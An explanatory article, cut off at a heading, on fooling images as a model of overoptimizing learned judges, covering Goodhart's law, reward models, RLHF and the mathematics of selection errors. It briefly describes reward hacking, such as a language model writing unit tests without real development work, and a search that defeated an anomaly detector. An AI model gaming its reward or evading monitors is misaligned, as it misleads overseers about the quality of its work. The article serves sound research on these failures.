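# Fooling images as a model of overoptimizing a learned judge

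## What are a fooling image, a proxy and Goodhart's law?

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognize but that an image classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. A typical example is a square of white-noise static that a neural network labels a lion with near certainty. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). They made such pictures by searching for the images that a classifier scored highest.

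Fooling images are related to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a real photograph with changes too faint for people to notice that make a classifier switch its label, for example from "lion" to "library". A fooling image needs no original photograph, and people see no object in it.

### Classifiers, confidence and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and outputs a score for each class it knows. A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. The classifier, a neural network, passes this list through many layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct class relative to the others. One of the networks Nguyen and colleagues used was a version of AlexNet, a classifier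 trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and no class for "none of these".

A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into confidences. If S(c) is the score of class c and there are K classes, then

confidence in c = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(K))]

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a picture scores 5 for lion, 2 for library and 1 for starfish. Softmax converts these scores into confidences of 93.6% for lion, 4.7% for library and 1.7% for starfish. If the lion score rises to 12 and the other scores stay the same, the confidence for lion rises above 99.99%.

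The confidences always add up to 100%, even for a picture of nothing, and they depend only on the gaps between scores. Leaving the lion score at 5 and lowering the other two by 7 points each gives the same 99.99%, although the picture contains no more evidence for "lion". For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the raw score instead of the confidence in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated pictures to show what a network had learned about each class. A confidence of 99.99% means that "lion" scored far higher than the other labels on the list, not that the picture closely resembles a lion.

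A search for a high-scoring picture can use the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry for each number in the picture, giving the rate at which the class score changes as that part of the picture gets brighter. The score rises when parts with positive entries are brightened or parts with negative entries are darkened. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that small changes to pixels with large gradients change the prediction most. The gradient is calculated by backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights. A search for a fooling image uses it to adjust the picture while the weights stay fixed.

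Gradient ascent repeats this step. It starts from noise or a plain image, computes the gradient, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and recomputes the gradient for the new image. Each change can be tiny because there are so many of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show that if each of n inputs to a linear model moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. For example, with a change of one brightness level in 255, an average weight size of 0.01 and 196,608 inputs, the score rises by about 7.7. This multiplies the odds of the label by more than two thousand if the other scores stay the same.

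An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of pictures, runs each one through the classifier and keeps those with the highest scores. It is slower than a gradient-based search, but because it needs no gradient, it works on any classifier whose scores the searcher can read.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A proxy is something people measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure. The classifier's confidence is a proxy for whether a person would see a lion in the picture. The classifier's builders cannot ask a person about every picture, so they train a network to judge pictures instead. The network is a learned judge, meaning any model trained on examples to score inputs. Its output is the proxy score, and the intended standard is what that score was meant to measure.

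Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to fail once people start optimizing them. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 in an article on monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

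Neither wording explains why the proxy fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In its simplest setting, a decision-maker cannot see the true goal G and accepts only options whose measurable metric M exceeds a threshold. The paper examines what happens to G as the threshold rises.

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high metric also selects for lucky noise. The photograph with the highest lion score out of ten thousand probably does show a lion, but a somewhat less clear one than its score suggests.
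- Extremal: the search reaches inputs unlike any on which people observed the link between metric and goal, and there the link no longer holds. Static that scores as a lion is an example, since nothing like it was among the training photographs.
- Causal: the metric and the goal go together without the metric causing the goal, so pushing up the metric leaves the goal where it was. Well-informed answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed.
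- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the metric. A website owner might hide a pattern in a page's background so that an image-based search engine ranks the page under an unrelated topic.

The variants differ in how much harm they do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the shortfall for the regressional case. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. A higher score still means a better option on average, so under these assumptions regressional error alone never makes it a mistake to pick the top scorer. Extremal error can make it a mistake, because beyond the familiar range a higher score may come with a worse result.

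Answer length can illustrate more than one variant of Goodhart's law, depending on why length and quality go together. If longer answers are better only up to a point, a judge trained on answers below that point may reward length without limit, which is an extremal error. The error is causal if length merely accompanies information. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which a language model writes unit tests, the small checks programmers use to catch mistakes, without the careful development work that usually goes with them, so the tests are no longer a sign of good code.

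The taxonomy is convenient, but people dispute its boundaries. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Usage also varies. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines "regressional" as a correlation that weakens under optimization, which Manheim and Garrabrant would in many cases count as extremal. The extremal variant explains most of the behavior of fooling images. The adversarial variant fits less well, despite the name "adversarial example", because gradient ascent on pixels isn't directed at any goal apart from the score.

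Gao and colleagues, who measured the effect in language models, use the word overoptimization for optimizing a proxy score so far that the true objective gets worse. The term can usefully include the milder case in which the true objective stops improving. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the mild case weak Goodhart, where further optimization is useless, and the severe case strong Goodhart, where it does harm. Which one occurs depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors compared with how often very good options turn up.

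### Reward models, policies and KL divergence

A second kind of learned judge, used with language models, is the reward model. This is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, meant to measure how much people would like the response. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response a person preferred. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). This is softmax with two classes, so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

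The policy is the language model that developers train to produce high-scoring responses. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, generate responses, and they adjust its weights to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. RLHF is now only one part of finishing a language model. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, such as unit tests or programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. These checkers are also proxies,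 but they are not learned judges.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change, so this method can only select responses that the policy might have generated anyway, though with a large n it can select very unusual ones.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far an optimized distribution has moved from the one it started as. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" half the time, and after training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If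 it always answers "yes" after training, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use a shortcut formula for the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows much more slowly than n. The best of 4 responses is about 0.64 nats from the original policy, the best of 1,000 about 5.9 and the best of 60,000 about 10.

In RLHF, developers often reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as. This penalty makes the starting model act as a prior, which here means a model of which inputs are ordinary, and keeps the search near those inputs. A search over raw pixels has no such prior unless someone adds one. Simonyan and colleagues added a crude one, a penalty on large pixel values.

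### The parts of the comparison

Image generation has two intermediate cases. A guided image generator starts from noise and uses a network trained on real pictures to remove it in many small steps. A classifier's gradient steers each step toward a chosen class. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks together. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

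| Case | Learned judge | Object of the search | Method of search | Intended standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Image classifier | The pixels of one picture | Evolution or gradient ascent | Whether a person would see the named object |
| Guided image generator | Image classifier | A picture emerging from noise | The generator's own steps, steered by the classifier's gradient | A natural-looking picture of the named object |
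| Generative adversarial network | Discriminator | The generator's weights | Gradient steps that raise the discriminator's score | Whether the pictures look like real ones |
| Language model trained on a reward model | Reward model | The policy's weights | Reinforcement learning | Which response people would prefer on reflection |

The last row changes slightly for best-of-n sampling, which searches over a batch of finished responses instead of the policy's weights.

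Some people who worry about advanced AI use the first row to predict what would happen in a more ambitious version of the last row. Suppose developers train a model of human values on examples of what people approve of, and a powerful AI then searches for the plan or future that the model scores highest. By analogy with the static lion, the AI would find something that the model rates as nearly perfect but that people would consider worthless or terrible. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for failures in today's language models. They say strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

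The rows also differ in ways that could matter a lot. A fooling image comes from a search over raw pixels against a frozen judge, one that doesn't learn during the search. The discriminator in a GAN keeps learning as the generator changes. A guided generator has a prior built from real pictures, and a policy starts out as a model of ordinary text. If these differences are enough to stop the search from ending in static, fooling images are a poor guide to what would happen with learned human values, so we need to test how well the comparison fits.

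## What happened when researchers searched for images a classifier would score highly?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped for recognizable pictures. People had already bred recognizable pictures with similar software by choosing the ones they liked. When the researchers used a classifier's confidence to select pictures instead, they got pictures that scored about as high as good photographs but looked to people like static or abstract patterns.

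The researchers searched for images that would score highly on one of two networks, LeNet or AlexNet. LeNet reads handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and it misreads 0.94% of the test digits. AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet's test photographs.

### How the search worked

Most of the pictures came from an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the best picture found so far for each class. It starts from random pictures and then repeats four steps:

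1. Pick one of the stored pictures at random.
2. Copy it with random changes, called mutations.
3. Run the copy through the classifier, which outputs a confidence for every class.
4. Store the copy as the new champion of any class in which it beats the old one.

A picture evolved to score highly as a bagel can become the highest-scoring picture for "pretzel" if a mutation raises its pretzel score enough. The algorithm never compares a picture with a photograph. Running a separate search for each class gave the same results but took more computation.

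Mutations change a picture's encoding, the form in which it is stored, so the choice of encoding affects what the search finds. A direct encoding stores each pixel separately, as one brightness value for a digit or as hue, saturation and brightness for an ImageNet picture. The values start as random noise. Each has a 10% chance of changing at first, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because the pixels change independently, nothing makes neighboring pixels match, and the pictures stay noisy.

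The other encoding stores each picture as a small program called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). A CPPN takes the coordinates x and y of one pixel and outputs that pixel's color. Running it at every position produces the whole picture. Its units apply simple functions to their inputs. Passing x through a bell curve gives the same value at equal distances left and right of the center, which makes the picture symmetric. Passing y through a sine wave makes a pattern that repeats from top to bottom. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, functions and connections, starting with very simple networks and adding units over time. Because the same network draws every pixel, a single mutation can widen every stripe in a picture.

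Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent. They started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus faint noise and adjusted the image until the classifier's confidence in one class reached 99.99%.

### What scores the pictures reached

With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each digit, an unrecognizable picture that the classifier labeled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPNs needed only a few generations. Their pictures had more strokes and regular shapes, but people still could not recognize them as digits.

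ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had a picture that scored 99% or more. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, and many of their pictures scored 99.99% or more. A typical CPPN picture scored about as high as a real test photograph that AlexNet classified correctly, for which the median confidence was 86.7%. Across all the test photographs, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3%.

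High-confidence images were harder to find for dogs and cats than for other classes. One possible reason is that ImageNet has so many pictures of them that the network learned them better. Another is that softmax confidence depends on the gap between a class's score and the scores of the other classes. A pattern that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" probably also raises it for "Blenheim spaniel", so neither gets a high confidence.

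Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that pulled each picture toward the average photograph, more recognizable features appeared, and the average confidence over their example classes fell slightly, to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, some pictures became clearer still, but confidence for many classes never reached 99%.

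### What the pictures shared with real objects

The pictures share some features with their target classes. The CPPN picture for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Pictures that LeNet labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to classifiers learning to separate classes rather than describe their members, so a search needs only the features that set a class apart.

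Many of the pictures repeat one part many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should give a lower score to a picture with many pairs of fox ears, since real photographs rarely show that. Independent runs found different patterns for the same class, which suggests that many different images can fool the classifier for each class.

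Nguyen and colleagues reported no test of how people saw the pictures. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN pictures, each with the classifier's label and a random label from another picture. People picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that people's agreement with the classifier on fooling images falls well short of recognizing the object. The paper reanalyzed a version of the test in which people chose from all 48 labels. They matched the classifier on about 10% of the pictures, against 2% for guessing, and the average was raised by a few pictures that resemble their class, such as a chain-link fence. In a new experiment, the wrong labels also fitted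 the picture's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On the directly encoded digits, agreement was no better than chance.

People can evidently see some of the features that raise the score, but those features fit many possible objects. AlexNet labeled the same pictures with more than 99% confidence, out of 1,000 possible labels. A few of the 2014 pictures, such as the fence, should not count as fooling images.

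### The comparison with PicBreeder

The experiment had a rough control, because people had already used CPPNs to breed pictures on a website called PicBreeder. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated them to make the next generation (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025). Visitors could also publish a picture or continue breeding from someone else's. They bred a recognizable butterfly in 90 generations and a skull in 74, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012).

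CPPNs can therefore draw recognizable objects, and the classifier could often recognize them too. When Nguyen and colleagues ran PicBreeder pictures through an ImageNet network, its first label was often related to the name the human breeder had chosen. The search could have found pictures that both people and the classifier recognized, but it found ones that the classifier scored highly and people could not recognize. The obvious conclusion is that the results differed because a classifier, rather than a person, selected the pictures.

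The comparison with PicBreeder isn't a clean experiment, though. PicBreeder visitors had no list of 1,000 objects to produce, so someone breeding an egg could switch to a teapot when one appeared, and could name the picture afterwards. The well-known examples are also the best of a large collection. In slides called *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 pictures by more than 1,000 users over seven years. Kumar and colleagues point out that most of what CPPNs can draw is uninterpretable blobs.

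A fixed target may make a picture much harder to evolve. In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve PicBreeder pictures again with the same algorithm, making each picture the explicit goal. They could not reproduce the skull or the butterfly. Someone told to breed a starfish on PicBreeder might also have ended up with a blob.

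A human judge, however, would not have called the blob a starfish with 99.99% confidence. Woolley and Stanley's search failed to reach its goal, whereas the search against the classifier reached its goal of a high score with a picture that was not a starfish. The picture shows the classifier's error regardless of what happened on PicBreeder. Because of the confounds, it is still unclear whether a human judge with the same fixed list of targets would have got recognizable pictures from the same search.

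*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) kept PicBreeder's open-ended procedure but replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The models had no target and chose pictures to breed, publish and rate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main judge, the runs produced some recognizable pictures, including a car and many near-photographic soda cans. A learned judge can thus guide CPPNs to recognizable objects, at least when nobody fixes the object in advance. But Gemini is a far stronger judge than AlexNet, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

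Runs with two weaker judges, both smaller models from the Qwen3-VL family, collapsed completely into noise. When the researchers gave Gemini many different personalities, each with its own tastes, uninterpretable patterns made up 10–20% of the published pictures. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial attacks and suggest that many of the simulated users may have shaped the same patterns to suit several tastes at once.

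### Attempts to repair the classifier

A natural remedy is to train the classifier on its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images, filled it with CPPN images from the search, trained a new network on the expanded dataset, and searched again.

Adding fooling images to the training data did not stop digit classifiers from being fooled. The researchers trained fifteen networks in sequence, counting the original, and added new fooling images each time. Median confidence in the new images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

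On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence that a new CPPN search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%, without making the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. The researchers put 9,000 fooling images in the new class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, because a smaller share had not prevented fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining helped here because CPPN pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

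However, the retrained network had learned to detect a style of drawing. When the researchers gave it 70 recognizable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class, though its training had included no CPPN pictures like them. Retraining does defend against CPPN searches, but it works partly by rejecting recognizable pictures along with fooling ones. The researchers did not report whether static or gradient ascent could still fool the new network.

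Another possible repair is to use several judges. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three networks: AlexNet, a close variant called CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet, whose design is quite different. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so one badly fooled network could not have produced the 231 high scores alone.

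The ensemble was vulnerable partly because networks share some of their errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by showing one network the pictures evolved against another:

| Pair of networks | Pictures given the same first label by both |
|---|---|
| Two ImageNet networks of the same design, with different random starting weights | 64.4% |
| Two digit networks of the same design, with different random starting weights | 46.0% |
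| GoogLeNet's pictures shown to AlexNet | 20.7% |
| AlexNet's pictures shown to GoogLeNet | 17.3% |

Two ImageNet networks would agree by chance on about 0.1% of the pictures, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. High confidence carried over much less often, with only 6.1% of the pictures getting the same label at 99% confidence or more from both ImageNet networks of the same design. The search exploits some patterns shared by networks trained on the same photographs and others specific to one set of weights.

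### Newer classifiers and image-text models

Later classifiers have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two more recent classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler method that starts with a black image, changes one color value of one random pixel, keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this 50,000 times.

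| Median confidence | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN search, as long as in 2014 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Direct encoding, as long as in 2014 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding, longer search | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| One pixel at a time | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures in the first two rows are close to the originals. The direct search scored low in 2014 because it stopped early, not because AlexNet had any special resistance to static. The original search tried about 8,000 pictures per class, and with 50,000 (third row) the median score on AlexNet rose from about 26% to nearly 100%. The vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static. The pixel-by-pixel method typically altered less than 4% of the picture and left the rest black.

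Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with a class for fooling images. This nearly stopped the direct search on ResNet-50, where the median score fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the same search still reached more than 99% on the other two networks. The pixel-by-pixel method got back above 97% on all three when allowed three times as many attempts. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new one. The newer result shows that this limited retraining is a weak defense, but it does not overturn the earlier ImageNet result.

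A search can also end in noise when it starts from a real photograph. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs that a classifier labelled correctly, keeping the score for that label high and each picture at least a set distance from the original. The photographs became colored noise, but the classifier still gave them the right label with about 100% confidence. This happened with small pictures in ten classes and with larger ImageNet photographs classified by a ResNet-152. In a trial on the small pictures, five people named the object correctly only 8% of the time at the largest distance. That figure rests on 12 answers, but in 83% of cases at that distance people said they couldn't tell what the picture showed.

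These pictures were tailored to one network. A second ImageNet classifier gave the same label to about 10% of them at a moderate distance and to none at the largest. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, chose the right label out of ten for 33% of the most altered ImageNet pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. An independent judge would therefore have caught most of them, provided the search didn't also target that judge.

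Borji tested whether detectors could catch images made to fool a classifier. One looked for low confidence and caught none, because the classifier was almost fully confident in its labels. Another measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of ordinary photographs, and it caught all of the small images. Borji then added that distance to the quantity the search was minimizing. Detection fell from 100% to zero, while the classifier still gave the intended label at least 99% of the time. The detector had become a second proxy that the search could optimize along with the classifier's score.

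Image-text models can also be fooled. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for and found single pictures that CLIP scored highly for widely varying captions, though the pictures were unrecognizable to people or unrelated to the captions. An image search engine built on CLIP could return such a picture for many unrelated queries.

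Unlike AlexNet, chat models that accept pictures can decline to name anything. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), GPT-4V answered a question about a photograph correctly, gave confused answers as the noise increased, and finally replied that it could not make out the details. But that noise was random, and AlexNet's median confidence was also low when the search against it was short, so a sensible response to random noise is weak evidence about what a long search would find. The closest test of a recent chat model is the PicBreeder experiment with Gemini, where uninterpretable patterns spread in the runs with many personalities even though nobody was searching for a high score.

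## Why does searching for a high score lead away from what the score was meant to measure?

A classifier learns which label best fits a picture, not whether the picture is ordinary. So a huge number of unrecognizable pictures can have high scores, and the score does not steer a search away from them. Whether the search only wastes effort or does real harm depends on how large the judge's errors can get and whether the largest ones favor bad options.

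### What a classifier leaves out

Let x be a picture and y a label. p(y|x) is the probability of the label given the picture, and p(x) is the probability of the picture, meaning how often it would turn up in the source of the training data. A discriminative model, such as AlexNet, estimates only p(y|x). A generative model estimates p(x), or the joint probability of pictures and labels, from which both p(x) and p(y|x) can be calculated.

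A picture can have a very high p(y|x) and a very low p(x). Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a particular square of static would appear once in 10^500 lion photographs and once in 10^510 library photographs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "lion" is 10^−500 / (10^−500 + 10^−510), or about 99.99999999%. That answer is correct if the picture must belong to one of the two classes, but it depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies, so it doesn't reflect how rare the picture is in both.

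Nearly all possible pictures look like the static. There are more than 10^473,000 possible color pictures of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 brightness levels per color channel. AlexNet has to divide all of these among its classes, although its training photographs are a tiny fraction of them. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the region a classifier assigns to a class is much larger than the region its training examples fill. A picture in that region that is far from the boundary with other classes can get high confidence without being close to any photograph. They suggest that a generative model might be harder to fool, because it could discount a confident label when p(x), the probability it gives the picture itself, is low.

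The results of Nguyen and colleagues fit this hypothesis. The pictures had distinguishing features without overall structure, and different runs found different patterns for the same class, as expected if the region is large. They also cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who traced large regions of high confidence to the nearly linear behavior of networks with many inputs. But nobody could test the main prediction in 2014, because generative models did not yet work well on pictures as large as ImageNet's.

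An estimate of p(x) is also a learned score, with errors that a search can exploit, as Borji's search exploited errors in the detector of unusual pictures. A low p(x) also does not make a picture meaningless, since a clear drawing of a teapot would be very unusual among photographs.

### A linear example

An example with invented numbers shows why a search moves into the unfamiliar part of image space. Suppose pictures can vary in 10,000 independent directions, but natural images vary in only 100 of them and are zero in the other 9,900. The judge's score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 familiar directions and 0.02 on each of the others.

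Tests on natural images can't reveal the 9,900 small weights, because those weights always multiply zero. Training doesn't correct them either. In a linear model trained by gradient steps, the weight on an input that is always zero keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it.

Gradient ascent moves the picture along each direction in proportion to its weight. The score gained from a direction is the distance moved times the weight, so it is proportional to the weight squared:

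- familiar directions: 100 × 0.1² = 1.00
- untested directions: 9,900 × 0.02² = 3.96

The untested directions supply 3.96 / 4.96, or about 80%, of the gain. Each contributes 1/25 as much as a familiar direction, but there are 99 times as many. If the search moved every direction by the same amount, their share would be 95%.

Now suppose that natural images have a standard deviation of 1 in each familiar direction. Their scores then also have a standard deviation of 1, so a score 10 points above average is higher than any photograph would get. Gradient ascent can raise the score by 10 points while moving each familiar direction by only 0.2 and each untested one by 0.04. The picture hardly changes in the ways that photographs differ from one another. A good prior roughly confines the search to the familiar directions. With only those directions available, the search would have to move each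 by a full standard deviation to gain 10 points, which would change the picture's recognizable content much more.

The example is simplified, since real classifiers are not linear and real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions. It also explains static better than it explains the CPPN pictures, whose stitching and buttons appear in photographs.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when the search creates nothing new and each of the judge's estimates is right on average, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worse than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is closely related to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

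Suppose the proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among options that score u, V and X have the same distribution and add up to u, so each averages u/2. The table gives the average result of picking the top scorer from batches of different sizes.

| Options to choose from | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the batch |
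|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner always disappoints, and the gap grows with the batch, but a bigger batch still produces a better winner.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the normal case to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, each extra point of a high proxy score raises the goal by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) points. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the one half in the example. The fraction doesn't change as selection gets stricter, so a proxy of this kind that helps at first keeps helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign" Goodhart for this result, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the very top scorers while the goal keeps rising.

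The amount of training data also limits how much selection can achieve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat training against a reward model as a choice among responses with normally distributed true values, and prove that the average gain cannot exceed σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}). σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. Doubling the limit by adding data requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, because the limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm.

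Picking the option with the highest estimate is more likely to do harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a company has five familiar projects that would each earn $1 million and five speculative ones that would each lose $1 million. Its estimates are unbiased, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $0.2 million for the familiar projects and $5 million for the speculative ones. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it will choose a losing one about 86% of the time.

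Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse". As quoted in the blog post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, the idea is that optimizing a proxy U for a value V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". Some errors raise the score, so an optimizer selects for them even if it wasn't designed to. A stronger optimizer searches more options and so finds larger errors. This is true of all the examples here, but the overrated winner in the table is still a better choice than a random option. Goodhart's curse therefore predicts disappointment, but predicting harm requires further assumptions.

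### When errors have heavy tails

One such assumption concerns the tails of the error's distribution, or how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. This means the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Personal wealth roughly follows this pattern, unlike height.

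If the true values remain standard normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1, the largest error among a million options is typically about 1,200 and the second largest about 770. The true values lie roughly between −5 and 5, so the option with the largest error wins almost regardless of its true value, and the winner is on average about as good as a random pick. In a small batch, the true value still affects which option wins. As the batch grows, the expected true gain therefore rises at first and then falls back towards zero.

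El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a similar result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with a power-law tail. In their calculations, as selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average it would have without selection. They suggest a rough limit on selection for such cases. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should not select a smaller share than the top 49% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

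They call this case "strong" Goodhart because the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the search drives the goal to its minimum, which is much worse than a return to the average. If the goal only returns to its average, the search has wasted effort and lost the gains of a milder search, but people are no worse off than if they hadn't searched.

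Searching for a high score gives a worse result than a random pick only if large errors coincide with low true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thicker where the true value is lower. Strong selection for a high score then drives the expected true value down without limit, because the most extreme scores come from the worst options.

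Selecting for high scores can stop improving the true value even when the errors aren't heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the true value is standard normal, and the judge makes normal errors of variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and no errors otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from this noisy band, so the average true value levels off as the score rises. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options at the top of the band need a smaller error to reach a high score. If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than the unselected average of 0. The judge would still be unbiased at every true value, and its scores would still be positively correlated with the true value over the whole population.

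*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Not knowing the breaking point is a good reason for caution. The argument from narrow conditions is weaker, because the examples of unlimited harm also require a particular pattern of errors, and nobody has measured how common that pattern is in learned judges.

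### Does a KL penalty help?

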